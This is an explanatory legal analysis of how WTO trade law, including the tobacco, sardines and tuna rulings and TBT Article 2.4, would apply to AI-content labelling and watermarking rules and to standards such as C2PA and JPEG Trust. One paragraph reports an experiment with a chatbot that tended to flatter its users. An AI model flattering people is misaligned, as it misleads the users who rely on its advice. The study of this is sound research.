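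The word "necessary" implies that some restriction is acceptable. According to *Australia* (2020), the WTO Appellate Body's report on tobacco packaging, a panel weighs how much the rule restricts trade, how much it contributes to the government's objective, and what could happen if the government did not achieve it.

The panel then usually compares the rule with alternatives that the complainant proposes. To succeed, an alternative must restrict trade less, make an equivalent contribution to the objective, and be reasonably available to the government. The panel can skip this comparison if the rule does not restrict trade, in which case the complaint fails, or if it restricts trade but contributes nothing to the objective. A rule that follows a relevant international standard also has a presumption in its favour.

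### Plain packaging for tobacco

Since December 2012, Australia has required shops to sell cigarettes in drab dark brown packs with no logos and larger graphic health warnings. The brand name must appear in a prescribed typeface no larger than 14 points. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia complained that the packs would not reduce smoking and prevented companies from competing through their brands.

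A panel rejected the complaints in June 2018, and Honduras and the Dominican Republic appealed. The Appellate Body had begun work on the case before it ran out of members, and it ruled in June 2020. It corrected one of the panel's four main conclusions under Article 2.2, but Australia still won.

| Question | Panel, 2018 | Appellate Body, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Does plain packaging help to reduce smoking? | Yes, it makes a "meaningful" contribution | Agreed, despite errors in the panel's treatment of statistics |
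| Does it restrict trade? | Yes, because people buy fewer imported cigarettes | Agreed |
| Would the alternatives restrict trade less? | The complainants had not shown this | Agreed |
| Would they reduce smoking as much? | The complainants had not shown this | Found that the panel had applied the test wrongly |

The panel had two bodies of evidence on whether plain packs worked. One was a set of studies done before the law took effect, mostly on whether the packs were less appealing, made health warnings more effective and misled fewer people about the risks. The complainants' experts attacked these studies, but an independent review for the British government had found the research sound, and the panel gave that review particular weight.

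Evidence from after 2012 was harder to interpret because the panel had at most three years of data and could not easily separate the effect of the packs from that of the larger warnings. The panel examined how smokers saw the packs, whether more of them tried to quit, and whether smoking and cigarette sales fell. Smoking declined faster after the change.

The Appellate Body found that the panel had denied the complainants due process in the way it criticised the parties' economic models on two technical grounds. The panel had also ignored the Dominican Republic's objections to Australia's model of cigarette sales, so its finding that the packs reduced sales did not stand. But the panel's overall conclusion survived, because it was entitled to give more weight to the evidence of expected effects than to the early results. The Appellate Body took the panel's word "meaningful" to describe a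 rather modest contribution.

The panel also had to assess the risks of failing to reduce smoking. It called the health consequences of tobacco "particularly grave", according to an explanation of the ruling by the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates tobacco.

### Why the alternatives failed

The complainants proposed four alternatives to plain packaging: raising the minimum age for buying tobacco from 18 to 21, raising tobacco taxes, running better public information campaigns, and having officials approve each pack design in advance. The appeal concerned only the minimum age and the taxes.

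Both alternatives could reduce smoking. American studies predicted that a higher minimum age would considerably reduce it in the long term, and the parties agreed that a 10% rise in cigarette prices would reduce demand by about 4%. The panel nevertheless concluded that neither would be equivalent to plain packaging, because neither changed the design of the packs and replacing one part of Australia's tobacco policy would weaken the whole.

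The Appellate Body rejected this reasoning. Australia's objective was to reduce smoking, and the pack design was only a means to that end. An alternative can be equivalent even if it works in a completely different way. If plain packaging works better alongside other measures, such as health warnings, a panel should count that benefit, but it must also consider how well the alternative would work alongside them.

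The complainants still lost because they had not shown that either alternative would restrict trade less. Australia imports all its tobacco products, so any policy that reduces smoking by the same amount reduces imports by the same amount. The WTO's one-page summary of the case, *Australia*, therefore describes the panel's error as having no effect on the result.

A government that uses AI labels to prevent deception needs people to recognise AI pictures, not to look at fewer of them. Another rule could achieve that just as well while costing foreign companies less, so a complainant would have a better chance of finding an alternative than Honduras had.

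### Whether an AI label restricts trade

The complainant would first have to show that the labelling rule limits trade, and the tobacco case makes this harder. The panel in that case did not accept that a rule restricts trade merely because it changes how companies compete. It was also not persuaded that changing the packs cost enough to limit imports.

Adding the letters "AI" to a picture costs almost nothing, but running a watermark, signed metadata and a public detector costs more, especially for a small company. The best evidence that the marking duty restricts trade would be that foreign companies had withdrawn a generator from the market, or decided not to launch one there, because of the duty. A complainant that could show only engineering costs would probably lose at this stage.

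It could also argue that visible labels put customers off. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a British survey experiment in which people were less interested in a policy if the text describing it had an AI label. If advertisers stopped buying foreign AI pictures for a similar reason, imports would fall, much as cigarette imports did. But the experiment measured interest in policies, not purchases of pictures, so a panel would want sales data.

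### Whether labels change what people believe

The next question is how much the labels contribute to preventing deception. The British experiment used a large probability sample of adults, so it is more representative than studies of online volunteers. An AI label made people think a text was less accurate, but it had no statistically significant effect on whether they supported the policy. Whether the text argued one side or both also made no significant difference.

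*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews studies of misleading social media posts, which had broadly similar findings. Labels describing how a post was made and labels warning that it could mislead both reduced belief in misleading posts. However, labels that only identified AI as the origin had little effect on people's intention to engage with a post, and warnings of harm were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation.

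Labels can also mislead. *Unspectacular Feed* describes another experiment, in which labels on AI images made people less likely to believe the false claims that the images illustrated. But participants also became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images, and more sceptical of true claims illustrated with labelled AI images. They seem to have used the label to judge whether the claim was true, although it described only the image.

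Unlabelled posts can benefit in the same way. When only some posts have a warning, people find the others more credible, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even if researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. It also describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Telling readers that AI had written a profile reduced their trust only if they believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles.

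Notices on chatbots may have even less effect. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people saw either no label or one of three notices on a chatbot that tended to flatter its users. A plain notice that the system was AI did not significantly change how people saw it, and every effect was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Notices that described the flattery made people see the chatbot as less objective, but had little effect on whether they followed its advice. Most participants may already have known that they were talking to AI, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a person.

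In *Beyond Simple Labelling*, a paper for an international association of advertising standards bodies, Shek cites a more favourable result from a Yahoo study, in which people who noticed an AI disclosure found the advertisement 73% more trustworthy. But Yahoo sells advertising, and Shek also cites studies in which people were less likely to believe or share labelled content.

A panel would probably find that visible labels make some contribution to a rule's objective, since several experiments show that they affect what people believe. A government could use this evidence directly if its stated objective were to prevent deception. It would have a weaker case if it claimed that labels stop misinformation from spreading, because labels that only disclose AI do little to change what people say they would share.

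### How often marks lead to a label

A hidden mark helps viewers only if it survives and software reads it. Journalists and researchers have tested this by making AI content, posting it and checking whether the platforms labelled it.

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts on five large platforms over three weeks in 2025 and found that all five repeatedly failed to label AI content. That year, The Washington Post also tested how eight platforms handled an AI video with C2PA metadata. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was AI-made, and its notice was hard to find, according to *Platform Transparency Falters*, a short account of the test.

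By March 2026 the results were better but still uneven. Indicator posted more than 200 images and videos, made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. IPTC reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools, but that labelling had significant gaps elsewhere.

Generators do not all leave the same signals, which may explain some of the gaps. For *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), researchers checked which signals AI files contained, uploaded the files to four platforms, and looked for labels 24 hours later. An OpenAI image had C2PA metadata and Google's SynthID watermark. An image from Grok, xAI's chatbot, had C2PA metadata but no SynthID. A Meta image had neither, only a simpler metadata field, so a platform that looked for C2PA alone would have missed it.

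Public detectors have gaps too. In August 2026, as the European and Californian duties took effect, Indicator ran 243 tests and found that seven companies did not appear to offer a dedicated public detector. Only one of the other companies had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator.

A complainant would cite these audits as proof that marking rules contribute little. But the platform tests mostly measured compliance with voluntary promises, rather than with legal duties to read marks, which China imposes and California will impose from January. Under the Appellate Body's reasoning, a panel should assess a marking duty together with such platform duties, because a mark is more useful when platforms have to look for it.

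An early case would also favour the defending government. A panel hearing a challenge to Article 50 now would have even less data than the tobacco panel had, and could again rely more on evidence of how the rule should work. That would be harder to justify in a few years if platforms were still failing to label most marked content.

The seriousness of the deception would also matter. A faked video of a candidate just before an election could do lasting damage, while a fake image of a beach in a hotel brochure might spoil a holiday. A rule that covers both would be easiest to challenge where the risk is small.

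### Accepting any robust mark

A complainant could propose that the government accept any mark that meets a performance test instead of prescribing a specific one. This would most obviously apply to China's AIGC metadata field, because Chinese platforms have to look for it and a foreign generator may already use C2PA. Accepting either would save foreign companies the cost of adding a second record.

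China could reply that a mark contributes nothing if platforms cannot read it. That is a good objection to accepting every mark a company invents, but a weak one to accepting C2PA, because its specification is public. The dispute would then depend on whether it is reasonable to make every Chinese platform install software that reads a second kind of mark. It probably is for the largest platforms, since several already run C2PA software abroad.

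This alternative would do little damage to Article 50, which does not name a technique and leaves the details to a voluntary Code.

### One layer or several

The Code's requirement for several layers of marking caused the strongest disagreement. In its response to the second draft, Google argued that one layer should be enough. It read Article 50(2), which requires output to be marked in "a machine-readable format", as allowing a single format. Google also objected that the draft treated robustness as an absolute standard, whereas the article takes account of cost and technical feasibility.

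The draft allowed a company to use a single technique if it could prove that the technique performed at least as well. Google pointed out that the draft didn't make clear whether a single technique had to match two particular ones or every possible combination. Google also wanted the techniques to be listed only as examples, and opposed compulsory public detectors because they could help attackers study the marks. The final Code kept both the layered marking and the detectors.

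WITNESS, a human rights organisation that helps people use video to document abuses, supported requiring several layers of disclosure in its comments on the first draft and considered this feasible with existing technology. A visible label gives viewers a quick cue, but it may disappear when somebody edits or reposts the content. Signed metadata can then still show a platform where the content came from. WITNESS also wanted the metadata to record a "recipe" of human and AI contributions, because a simple AI label hides the fact that much content is a mixture of both.

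Google and WITNESS both have an interest in the outcome. Google operates image generators and would have to pay for the extra layers. WITNESS would not have to pay for them, and it works with people whose genuine footage loses its value if nobody can tell it from a fake.

A complainant before a WTO panel would have to show that one layer prevents as much deception as two, which would be difficult because metadata and watermarks fail in different circumstances. After the tobacco appeal, the EU would need evidence that more pictures become unrecognisable as AI-generated with one layer than with two. It could not simply answer that the second layer is part of a comprehensive policy.

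Such evidence is scarce. *AI Watermarking* (2026) notes that Google and Meta have published papers and code for their watermarks, but that it is unclear how closely these match the systems they use. A panel would have to rely on companies' own tests or appoint experts. The lack of data would hurt the complainant more, because the complainant bears the burden of proof.

WITNESS also noted that once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), anyone can run the model and produce content without the required marks, however many layers of marking a rule requires. It therefore wanted developers to build marking into such models during training. A rule does not have to reach every offender to contribute to its objective, even if a complainant argues that it burdens honest companies while others ignore it.

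### Labelling only deceptive content

Industry groups have also argued that too many labels will make people stop noticing them. CCIA's *AI Act's Transparency Code Risks User Fatigue and Technical Deadlock, Roundtable Concludes* (2025), a press release from a trade association of technology companies, warns of "labelling fatigue" and compares it to "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear all the time. The association argued that labels would lose all meaning if people had to label spell-checked emails and filtered photographs. These examples are somewhat unfair to Article 50, which exempts standard editing from marking and limits visible labels to deep fakes and some published text.

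Shek argues that an advertisement without AI content can mislead as easily as one made with AI, and that advertising law already prohibits misleading advertisements of either kind. Shek would require disclosure only where the use of AI could materially affect a reasonable consumer's understanding or decision. Lisinska and Castro, in *Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short*, go further and oppose a general mandate. They prefer voluntary provenance labels for all online content, whether made by people or AI, with separate rules against specific harms such as fraud.

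Existing advertising law would not count as an alternative to a disclosure rule in a WTO case. In the dispute over Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, the Appellate Body refused to accept measures Brazil already had in place as alternatives to the ban. A complainant would have to propose something new, such as higher fines for deceptive pictures or a duty to label only pictures that could mislead a buyer.

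That proposal would matter most in a case against China, where AI generators must label many harmless pictures. China could not defeat it by defining its objective as labelling all AI content, because the tobacco ruling separates an objective from the means of achieving it. If the objective is to prevent deception, a label on an obvious cartoon contributes very little to it.

China would have a stronger argument for labelling realistic pictures. When a picture of a hotel room is generated, the provider cannot know whether the customer will use it in a novel or in a fraudulent advertisement, so a label limited to deceptive uses would often come too late. The implied truth effect also supports China, because with fewer labels, more AI pictures would look trustworthy for lacking one. The evidence for labelling fatigue is weaker, since CCIA presents it as a prediction and cites no experiment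 on AI labels.

The complainant's case for a narrower duty would therefore be most convincing where the person who publishes the picture adds the label, as in the EU. For labels that the generator adds, the complainant could at most propose exempting content that nobody would mistake for real.

### Defending a label on a service

If AI pictures are services, a government that has breached a GATS duty can rely on the exceptions in Article XIV. These include exceptions for enforcing laws against deceptive practices and for measures necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order.

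Most labelling rules would fit best under the exception for deceptive practices. A footnote limits the public order exception to cases where there is a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. A wave of fake videos during an election might meet that test, but unlabelled holiday pictures would not.

The United States relied on the exception for morals and order in *US – Gambling*. In 2005 the Appellate Body accepted that US laws against remote betting were necessary, given concerns such as organised crime and underage gambling. Antigua had argued that the United States should have negotiated with it first, but the Appellate Body replied that talks with an uncertain outcome are not an alternative measure. A government defending a labelling rule could likewise argue that it did not have to negotiate before adopting the rule. The United States still lost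 under the article's introductory clause, because it had not shown that it applied the ban equally to American companies that took remote bets on horse races.

The security exception, in GATS Article XIV *bis*, is much narrower. It lets a government take action that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, but only if the action relates to military supplies or nuclear materials, or is taken in "time of war or other emergency in international relations". The United States maintains that each government decides for itself whether the exception applies. In 2019, a panel on Russian transit restrictions rejected that view of the nearly identical GATT clause and held that panels can examine whether an emergency exists.

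A labelling dispute later tested that approach. In 2020 the United States required goods from Hong Kong to carry a label giving their origin as China, citing national security. A panel found in December 2022 that relations between the United States and Hong Kong were not bad enough to count as an emergency. The United States appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members, so the ruling never became binding.

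### Control of information and cybersecurity as objectives

Some governments regulate AI content partly to control what people can say and see. WTO law gives them considerable freedom to choose that goal. Panels have accepted that public morals differ between countries, and the list of objectives in TBT Article 2.2 is open-ended. Panels look more closely at whether the means are necessary to achieve the goal.

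In *China – Publications*, a dispute over foreign books, films and music, China allowed only certain state-owned companies to import some of these products. It argued that this protected public morals because the companies screened the content. The United States did not contest China's right to censor imports, but proposed that the government do the screening itself and let other companies import. In 2009 the Appellate Body agreed that this alternative was reasonably available and ruled against the import monopoly, though China could still censor imports.

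A labelling rule could also be found to restrict trade more than necessary. A panel would probably let China identify AI content on its platforms. But if a government allowed only approved domestic companies to check foreign pictures for marks, a complainant could propose letting anyone who met published criteria do the checks.

Cybersecurity is a more ambiguous objective. The TBT Agreement recognises national security as an objective even without an emergency, so a government could more easily invoke it for a camera or a phone than for an online service. The government would still have to explain how the required mark improves security. A watermark might expose a fake video of a company director ordering a payment, but it does not stop anyone from breaking into a network. Security could also justify less disclosure, since Google objected to public detectors on the grounds that they help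 attackers.

A government's choice of objective would matter most for the parts of a rule that do little for ordinary viewers. A complainant could argue that a simple AI flag would prevent deception just as well as the provider code and content number that China requires in metadata. China could answer that investigators need the extra data to trace fraud. The United States would find it hard to argue that the content number is unnecessary, because California's act, as it stood in August, required a similar identifier.

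## Which AI standards governments are bound to use

A government that cannot propose a less restrictive alternative to a foreign labelling rule may still have a case under Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement, which requires countries to base technical regulations on relevant international standards. It could argue that the other country should have adopted an international marking format instead of inventing its own.

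The duty extends to standards whose completion is "imminent", but a government only has to use the parts relevant to its regulation. The article, as reproduced in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, gives climate, geography and fundamental technological problems as examples of reasons a standard might be ineffective or inappropriate.

A regulation must be "in accordance with" the standard to be presumed, under Article 2.5, not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. This is stricter than the requirement in Article 2.4 to use the standard as a basis. In a dispute over hormones in beef, which concerned similar words in another WTO agreement, the Appellate Body held that "based on" does not mean the same as "conform to". A labelling rule that started from an international format but changed several of its fields might therefore comply with Article 2.4 without qualifying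 for the presumption.

### What the sardines dispute settled

The leading case on Article 2.4 is *EC – Sardines*, in which Peru objected to a European regulation that reserved the name "preserved sardines" for one species. A 1978 standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the United Nations body for food standards, let sellers use the word "sardines" for 20 other species if they added a country, a geographic area, the species or its common name. Peru's canners could have sold "Peruvian sardines" under the Codex standard, but not under the European regulation.

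The EU argued that the Codex standard did not count because Codex might not have adopted it by consensus. In its 2002 report, the WTO Appellate Body replied that the TBT Agreement does not require consensus. The ISO/IEC guide from which the agreement takes its vocabulary includes consensus in its definition of a standard, but the Appellate Body concluded that the TBT negotiators had deliberately left it out of theirs.

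The Appellate Body rejected the EU's further argument that the Codex standard was not "relevant" because it covered many kinds of fish while the regulation covered only one. A standard is relevant if it bears upon the subject of the regulation, and this regulation affected the other species by denying them the name. The Appellate Body compared the EU's argument to a claim that a minimum driving age of 16 has nothing to do with people under 16.

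The two sides then disagreed about what it means to use a standard "as a basis". The EU argued that a "rational relationship" between the standard and the regulation was enough. The Appellate Body wanted a "very strong and very close relationship", though it declined to define this fully. It held only that a regulation that contradicts a standard cannot be based on it. The EU could not defend its regulation by pointing to the one clause of the Codex standard it had followed, because a government has to use all the relevant parts.

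As well as the contradiction, Peru had to prove that the Codex standard was capable of achieving the EU's objectives of market transparency, consumer protection and fair competition, and suitable for doing so. The panel had asked the EU to show that the standard was ineffective or inappropriate, but the Appellate Body put the burden on Peru, as the complainant. The EU's case depended on its claim that European shoppers understood "sardines" to mean a single species. The evidence did not establish this for most member states, so Peru won. In 2003 the EU agreed to let Peru's canners use the word "sardines" together with the scientific name of their species.

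Peru had worried that a complainant cannot know enough about another government's reasons to carry this burden. The Appellate Body answered that Article 2.5 obliges a government to explain its regulation when another member asks. A member that objects to China's metadata format could therefore begin by asking China to justify it.

The EU's regulation dated from 1989, before the WTO existed, but the Appellate Body held that Article 2.4 applies to existing regulations as well as new ones. Governments wrote their AI labelling rules before most of the standards were ready. If ISO publishes a relevant standard next year, China, the EU and the United States cannot avoid it merely because their laws are older.

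### Which bodies count as international

In the sardines case, the EU accepted that Codex was an international body, so the question of who can write an international standard did not arise. That question came up in *US – Tuna II*, where Mexico argued that the United States should have based its label on the dolphin-safe definition in the 1999 dolphin agreement. The panel accepted the definition as an international standard but found that Mexico had not shown that it was effective and appropriate for meeting the American objectives. Both governments appealed, according to *Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement* (2014), which reproduces the start of the Appellate Body's analysis.

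The WTO Appellate Body decided the point on membership. It held that an international standardising body must have recognised activities in standardisation and be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. New countries could join the dolphin agreement only by invitation, which required a consensus of the existing parties. Mexico called the invitation a formality, but it could not prove that any country that asked for one would automatically receive it.

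The ruling set a demanding test. *Tuna* (2012), a commentary on a trade law blog, observes that the WTO itself would fail it, because a country must negotiate terms with existing members before joining.

To define openness, the Appellate Body relied on six principles for international standards that the TBT Committee had adopted in 2000:

1. Transparency: people in every WTO member can easily find out about planned and draft standards and have time to comment on them.
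2. Openness: the relevant bodies of all WTO members can join and take part at every stage, without discrimination.
3. Impartiality and consensus: the process does not favour any supplier, country or region, and it seeks agreement among those involved.
4. Effectiveness and relevance: the standard responds to regulatory and market needs and does not distort the global market.
5. Coherence: the body avoids duplicating the work of other international bodies.
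6. Development dimension: the body helps developing countries to take part.

The second principle decided the tuna case. SAC/TC265's *世界贸易组织(WTO)对标准化有哪些要求?* (what the WTO requires of standardisation) gives its wording in English and Chinese. The other principles are also useful evidence, because the Appellate Body considered that following the principles makes it easier for a body to show that its standardisation work is "recognised". *How Does the Regular Work of WTO Influence Regional Trade Agreements?* (McDaniels, Molina and Wijkström, 2018) calls the principles arguably the most important decision the committee had taken in more than twenty years, and looks for signs of them in 260 regional trade agreements.

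The principles do not name any organisation, and governments disagree about which ones qualify. EU law recognises only three international standards bodies: ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The United States has long argued that other organisations can qualify if their procedures are good enough. Weiss (2016) makes the same argument on the website of ASTM, an American standards organisation that would benefit if it were accepted.

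### The C2PA specification and its ISO version

C2PA's industry specification for signed provenance metadata is the obvious candidate for an international standard on AI content. Version 2.3 came out in February 2026, and large companies already use it, but wide use does not make a document an international standard under the TBT Agreement.

Its main weakness is the membership rule. A copy of C2PA's charter allows new parties to join "upon Approval of the Steering Committee". This resembles the invitation in the tuna case, although companies rather than governments decide who joins. C2PA would have better evidence than Mexico had if it could show that the committee approves every qualified applicant, including national standards bodies. However, a panel would also want to know who controls the standard's text. When TikTok moved from general membership to the steering committee in July 2026,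 C2PA (2026) announced that the company would help guide technical development, which suggests that general members have less influence.

If the C2PA specification is not an international standard, governments can still use it, but they have no duty to, and a rule based on it would not qualify for the presumption in Article 2.5.

ISO could solve the membership problem by adopting the text as its own standard. According to ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*, the draft ISO 22144, *Authenticity of information – Content Credentials*, describes the C2PA architecture, including how to create and process a signed manifest and decide whether to trust the signer. National standards bodies from any WTO member can join ISO, so its standards should pass the test from the tuna case.

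ISO has made slow progress on ISO 22144, its standard on the authenticity of information. A typical ISO standard moves from a committee draft to a Draft International Standard (DIS), which needs approval from at least 75% of the member bodies that vote, and then to a confirmation vote on a final draft (FDIS) (ISO, 2026). In January 2025, ISO's *Authenticity of Information* listed ISO 22144 as a DIS open for comments and votes. The European Broadcasting Union expected approval by 2025 or 2026 (EBU, 2025). But in July 2026, DIN's *Authenticity of information*, the German standards body's project page, still showed only the January 2025 draft. This is weak evidence that the text remains unfinished, because national pages can lag behind ISO. An extension for PDF files was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in August 2025, according to ISS's *Authenticity of information*.

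ASIS&T, an association of information scientists, voted against the draft of ISO 22144. It had no objection to the technical details but wanted ISO to check the versions of the other standards the draft cites. A few such votes would not matter for Article 2.4, since under the sardines ruling a standard does not have to be adopted by consensus.

China might object that companies wrote most of the text in C2PA, a coalition with restricted membership, before ISO's members could vote on it. The openness principle covers every stage of a standard's development, so the objection has some force. A panel would probably still accept the standard, because ISO would be the body approving it and ISO's members could comment on the draft, demand changes and vote it down.

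An ISO text stays fixed until ISO revises it, while the C2PA specification keeps changing. A company that follows the latest version of C2PA might therefore depart from the version that governments have to use.

### JPEG Trust, watermarks and the ITU

ISO and IEC have already published a standard on provenance, JPEG Trust (ISO/IEC 21617), so a complainant need not wait for ISO 22144. The standard comes from JPEG, the group behind the common image format. JPEG works under the ITU and under JTC 1, the joint ISO and IEC technical committee on information technology. JPEG Trust has four parts, and EVS, the Estonian standards body, confirms that the first edition of Part 1 came out in 2025.

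JPEG Trust collects "trust indicators" about a file, such as who made it and whether anyone has changed it. An organisation can write a trust profile that states which indicators matter for its purpose. Software compares the file with the profile and produces a trust report. A newspaper's profile for a photograph of a flood could be much stricter than a hotel's profile for a photograph in a brochure.

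JPEG Trust overlaps with C2PA. The ISO/IEC draft of Part 1 covers manifests, hashes, timestamps and digital signatures, and an annex explains how JPEG Trust relates to Content Credentials. The second edition is aligned with version 2.1 of the C2PA specification (JPEG, 2025). It is unclear whether that edition has been published. JPEG (2026) described it as published in a June report, but Pinheiro (2026) wrote in *JPEG Column* after the July meeting that it was still "progressing towards publication". The first edition counts as an international standard in either case.

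C2PA also builds on an older ISO standard, JUMBF, or ISO 19566-5 (C2PA, 2025). JUMBF specifies a container for storing data in a media file, so a complainant could argue that it is relevant to how metadata is attached. It would help little in deciding what the metadata must record about AI.

Part 3 of JPEG Trust may prove more important for governments that require watermarks. It specifies watermarking tools and methods for assessing them, and labelling AI-generated media is one of its intended uses. JPEG (2026) presented it as a response to governments' "urgent calls" for watermarking. Part 3 became a committee draft in January 2026 and a draft international standard in April, and was still at that stage in July. By then Part 2, on trust profiles and reports, had reached the final draft stage.

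The TBT Agreement does not define "imminent". A final draft such as Part 2 fits the word best, since only a confirmation vote remains. A DIS has substantial support but can still change or fail. In July, JPEG was also considering restructuring the whole family of standards, which makes it harder to argue that Part 3's content was settled, so a government could reasonably wait for the final text.

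Another JTC 1 project could help lawmakers with definitions. ISO's *Information technology* lists ISO/IEC 26080-1, a vocabulary for media authenticity that includes terms for forgery and methods of countering it. It was still a committee draft, too early a stage to call its completion imminent.

The ITU is open to the governments of nearly every country, so its recommendations would generally pass the membership test even though they are voluntary. A Japanese Standards Association (JSA) list of authenticity standards includes three ITU projects: guidelines for implementing digital watermarks, a framework for authenticating multimedia, and criteria for assessing services that check whether a video is authentic. The list gives them working names such as H.MMAUTH, which the ITU uses until it approves a recommendation and numbers it, and governments have no duty to use them at that stage.

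The ITU, ISO and IEC also run a joint effort on media authenticity, which published papers for policymakers and industry in July 2025. EEJournal reports that contributors included C2PA, JPEG, WITNESS and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. The papers give recommendations on using standards but are not standards themselves.

### European and Chinese standards

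European standards organisations write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the corresponding EU law. European national bodies take the decisions on these standards, so they are regional and do not bind other WTO members. The AI Act's provision on harmonised standards applies to high-risk systems and general-purpose models and does not mention Article 50, which covers marking and labelling. For these, the EU relies on its Code of Practice.

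Regional bodies may also sign the TBT Agreement's code for voluntary standards, which USITO's *Key ICT Policy Principles* reproduces. Signatories must use international standards as a basis for their own, with similar exceptions. A future European watermarking standard would therefore have to take account of JPEG Trust.

GB 45438-2025 is a national document, so other governments have no duty to use it. Because it is a technical regulation, Article 2.4 requires it to follow international standards.

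| Text | Latest reported status | International standard? | What it could govern |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA specification | Version 2.3, February 2026 | Doubtful, because of its membership rule | Signed metadata |
| ISO 22144 | Draft; publication not shown by July 2026 | Yes, once published | Signed metadata |
| JPEG Trust, Part 1 | Published in 2025 | Yes | Provenance records |
| JPEG Trust, Part 3 | DIS in July 2026 | Yes, once published | Watermarks and tests for them |
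| ISO/IEC 26080-1 | Committee draft | Not yet | Definitions |
| ITU projects | Listed under working names | Once approved | Watermarking, authentication, detection services |
| European harmonised standards | No role under Article 50 | No, regional | Nothing under Article 50 at present |
| GB 45438-2025 | In force since September 2025 | No, national and mandatory | Visible labels and metadata in China |

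### What an ISO text would mean for China's metadata

If ISO publishes ISO 22144, a government could complain that China should have used it for the hidden mark instead of the AIGC field. The standard would probably be relevant, because it and China's rules for the hidden mark both specify how a file records its origin. It would not be relevant to China's rules for visible labels, such as the minimum character height.

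China could argue that its rule does not contradict the standard, since one file can hold both an AIGC field and a signed manifest. The sardines regulation, by contrast, prohibited a name that the Codex standard allowed. But avoiding a contradiction is only the minimum requirement. China designed the AIGC field separately and does not require a signature, so it is hard to see a "very strong and very close relationship" between its rule and the standard.

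The rule for platforms comes closer to a contradiction, because the data that Chinese platforms must add after upload can trigger a tampering warning. But China does not forbid platforms from adding a new signed manifest, which would prevent the warning.

The complainant would then have to show that ISO 22144 could achieve China's objectives. The complainant has a good case for identifying confirmed AI content, because C2PA designed its format to be extended, so a manifest could also carry China's provider code and content number. The "possible" and "suspected" categories are more difficult because they depend on what users declare and what the platform's own software detects, but a platform could still record its conclusion in a new manifest.

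China's better argument would be that it is inappropriate to make Chinese platforms depend on C2PA's list of trusted certificate authorities, which a foreign industry group controls. That would justify a separate Chinese list more easily than a separate metadata format. A panel would also ask why China, if its objective is to prevent deception, needs an unsigned field that anyone can forge.

If China lost such a case, it could keep the AIGC field but also let companies put the same information into an ISO manifest, and require platforms to read both.

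### What it would mean for the EU's Code

The EU could defend its rules more easily, because neither Article 50(2) nor the Code prescribes a metadata format. A company could use ISO 22144 for the signed metadata that the Code requires. The EU could argue that a rule that allows the standard does not contradict it, and that performance requirements are preferable to detailed designs under the TBT Agreement.

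A complainant could reply that a law is not based on a standard it never mentions. The Appellate Body left room for this argument when it declined to define what relationship between the two is required. But the practical harm would be small if national authorities accepted the ISO format, and a government is unlikely to bring a case without practical harm.

The Code's second compulsory mark is a watermark. If ISO 22144 were the only relevant standard, the EU could defend the extra mark by showing that metadata does not survive a screenshot, so a metadata standard would be ineffective for an objective that includes keeping pictures recognisable as AI-generated after people share them. Once JPEG Trust Part 3 is finished, the EU would also have to consider whether the Code's watermark requirements fit with it. The two would conflict if a watermark passed JPEG's assessment but failed the Code's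 test for printing and rescanning. The EU could still argue that it needed the tougher test to achieve its chosen level of protection.

If the Code counts as a voluntary standard, Article 2.4 of the TBT Agreement does not apply to it, but the agreement's annex contains much the same duty to use international standards.

### California's own test

From January 2027, California's AB 853 requires large platforms to detect provenance data that complies with "widely adopted specifications adopted by an established standards-setting body". The law does not name C2PA, ISO or any other organisation.

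The phrase in California's law sets two conditions, one on how many companies use a standard and the other on whether an established body adopted it. Neither matches the TBT test, which under the tuna ruling depends on who could take part in writing the standard. C2PA's specification is widely used, and most readers would assume the legislature had it in mind. But unless ISO publishes a version of it, a platform could dispute whether a coalition founded in 2021 is an "established standards-setting body".

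The reverse problem could arise with JPEG Trust. ISO and IEC are plainly established standards bodies, so the first part of JPEG Trust is an international standard whether or not anyone uses it. If few companies adopted it, platforms in California would not have to read it. A foreign company that marked its pictures with JPEG Trust could then complain that California had ignored an international standard. The United States would answer that platforms cannot support every format, and that a standard with hardly any users is an ineffective way to inform the public. Neither *EC – Sardines* nor *US – Tuna II* tested that argument.

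The act's wording might even cover China's AIGC field, because China's standards authority is an established body and the field is compulsory across a very large market. The act does not state where a specification must be "widely adopted". California's attorney general would probably read the phrase to mean adoption in the United States or worldwide, but a Chinese company could contest that.

An open reference of this kind has an advantage under Article 2.4. If ISO 22144 came into wide use, the duty to read it would apply without a new law, whereas China would have to amend its Measures or its mandatory standard to impose the same duty.

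### Where governments remain free

Governments have no duty to use an international standard where none covers the matter. None of the texts in the table, apart from China's own, prescribes the wording, size or position of a visible AI label. The EU can therefore prefer the acronym "AI", and China can require Chinese characters, without breaching Article 2.4. Governments can also set their own rules on who must label a deep fake and whether a satirical film is exempt. All these rules must still comply with the TBT rules on discrimination and necessity.

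If ISO standardised an AI icon, evidence about local audiences would matter, as it did in the sardines dispute, which the EU lost in 2002. The Commission's user tests favoured icons with an added word, which would help the EU argue that a wordless international symbol was ineffective in Europe. A government that only asserted that its citizens would be confused would be in the same position as the EU was in the sardines dispute.

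Developing countries have more freedom, because Article 12.4 of the TBT Agreement recognises that they should not be expected to use international standards that do not suit their development, financial and trade needs. India could invoke the article if a standard required certificates or software that small Indian companies could not afford.

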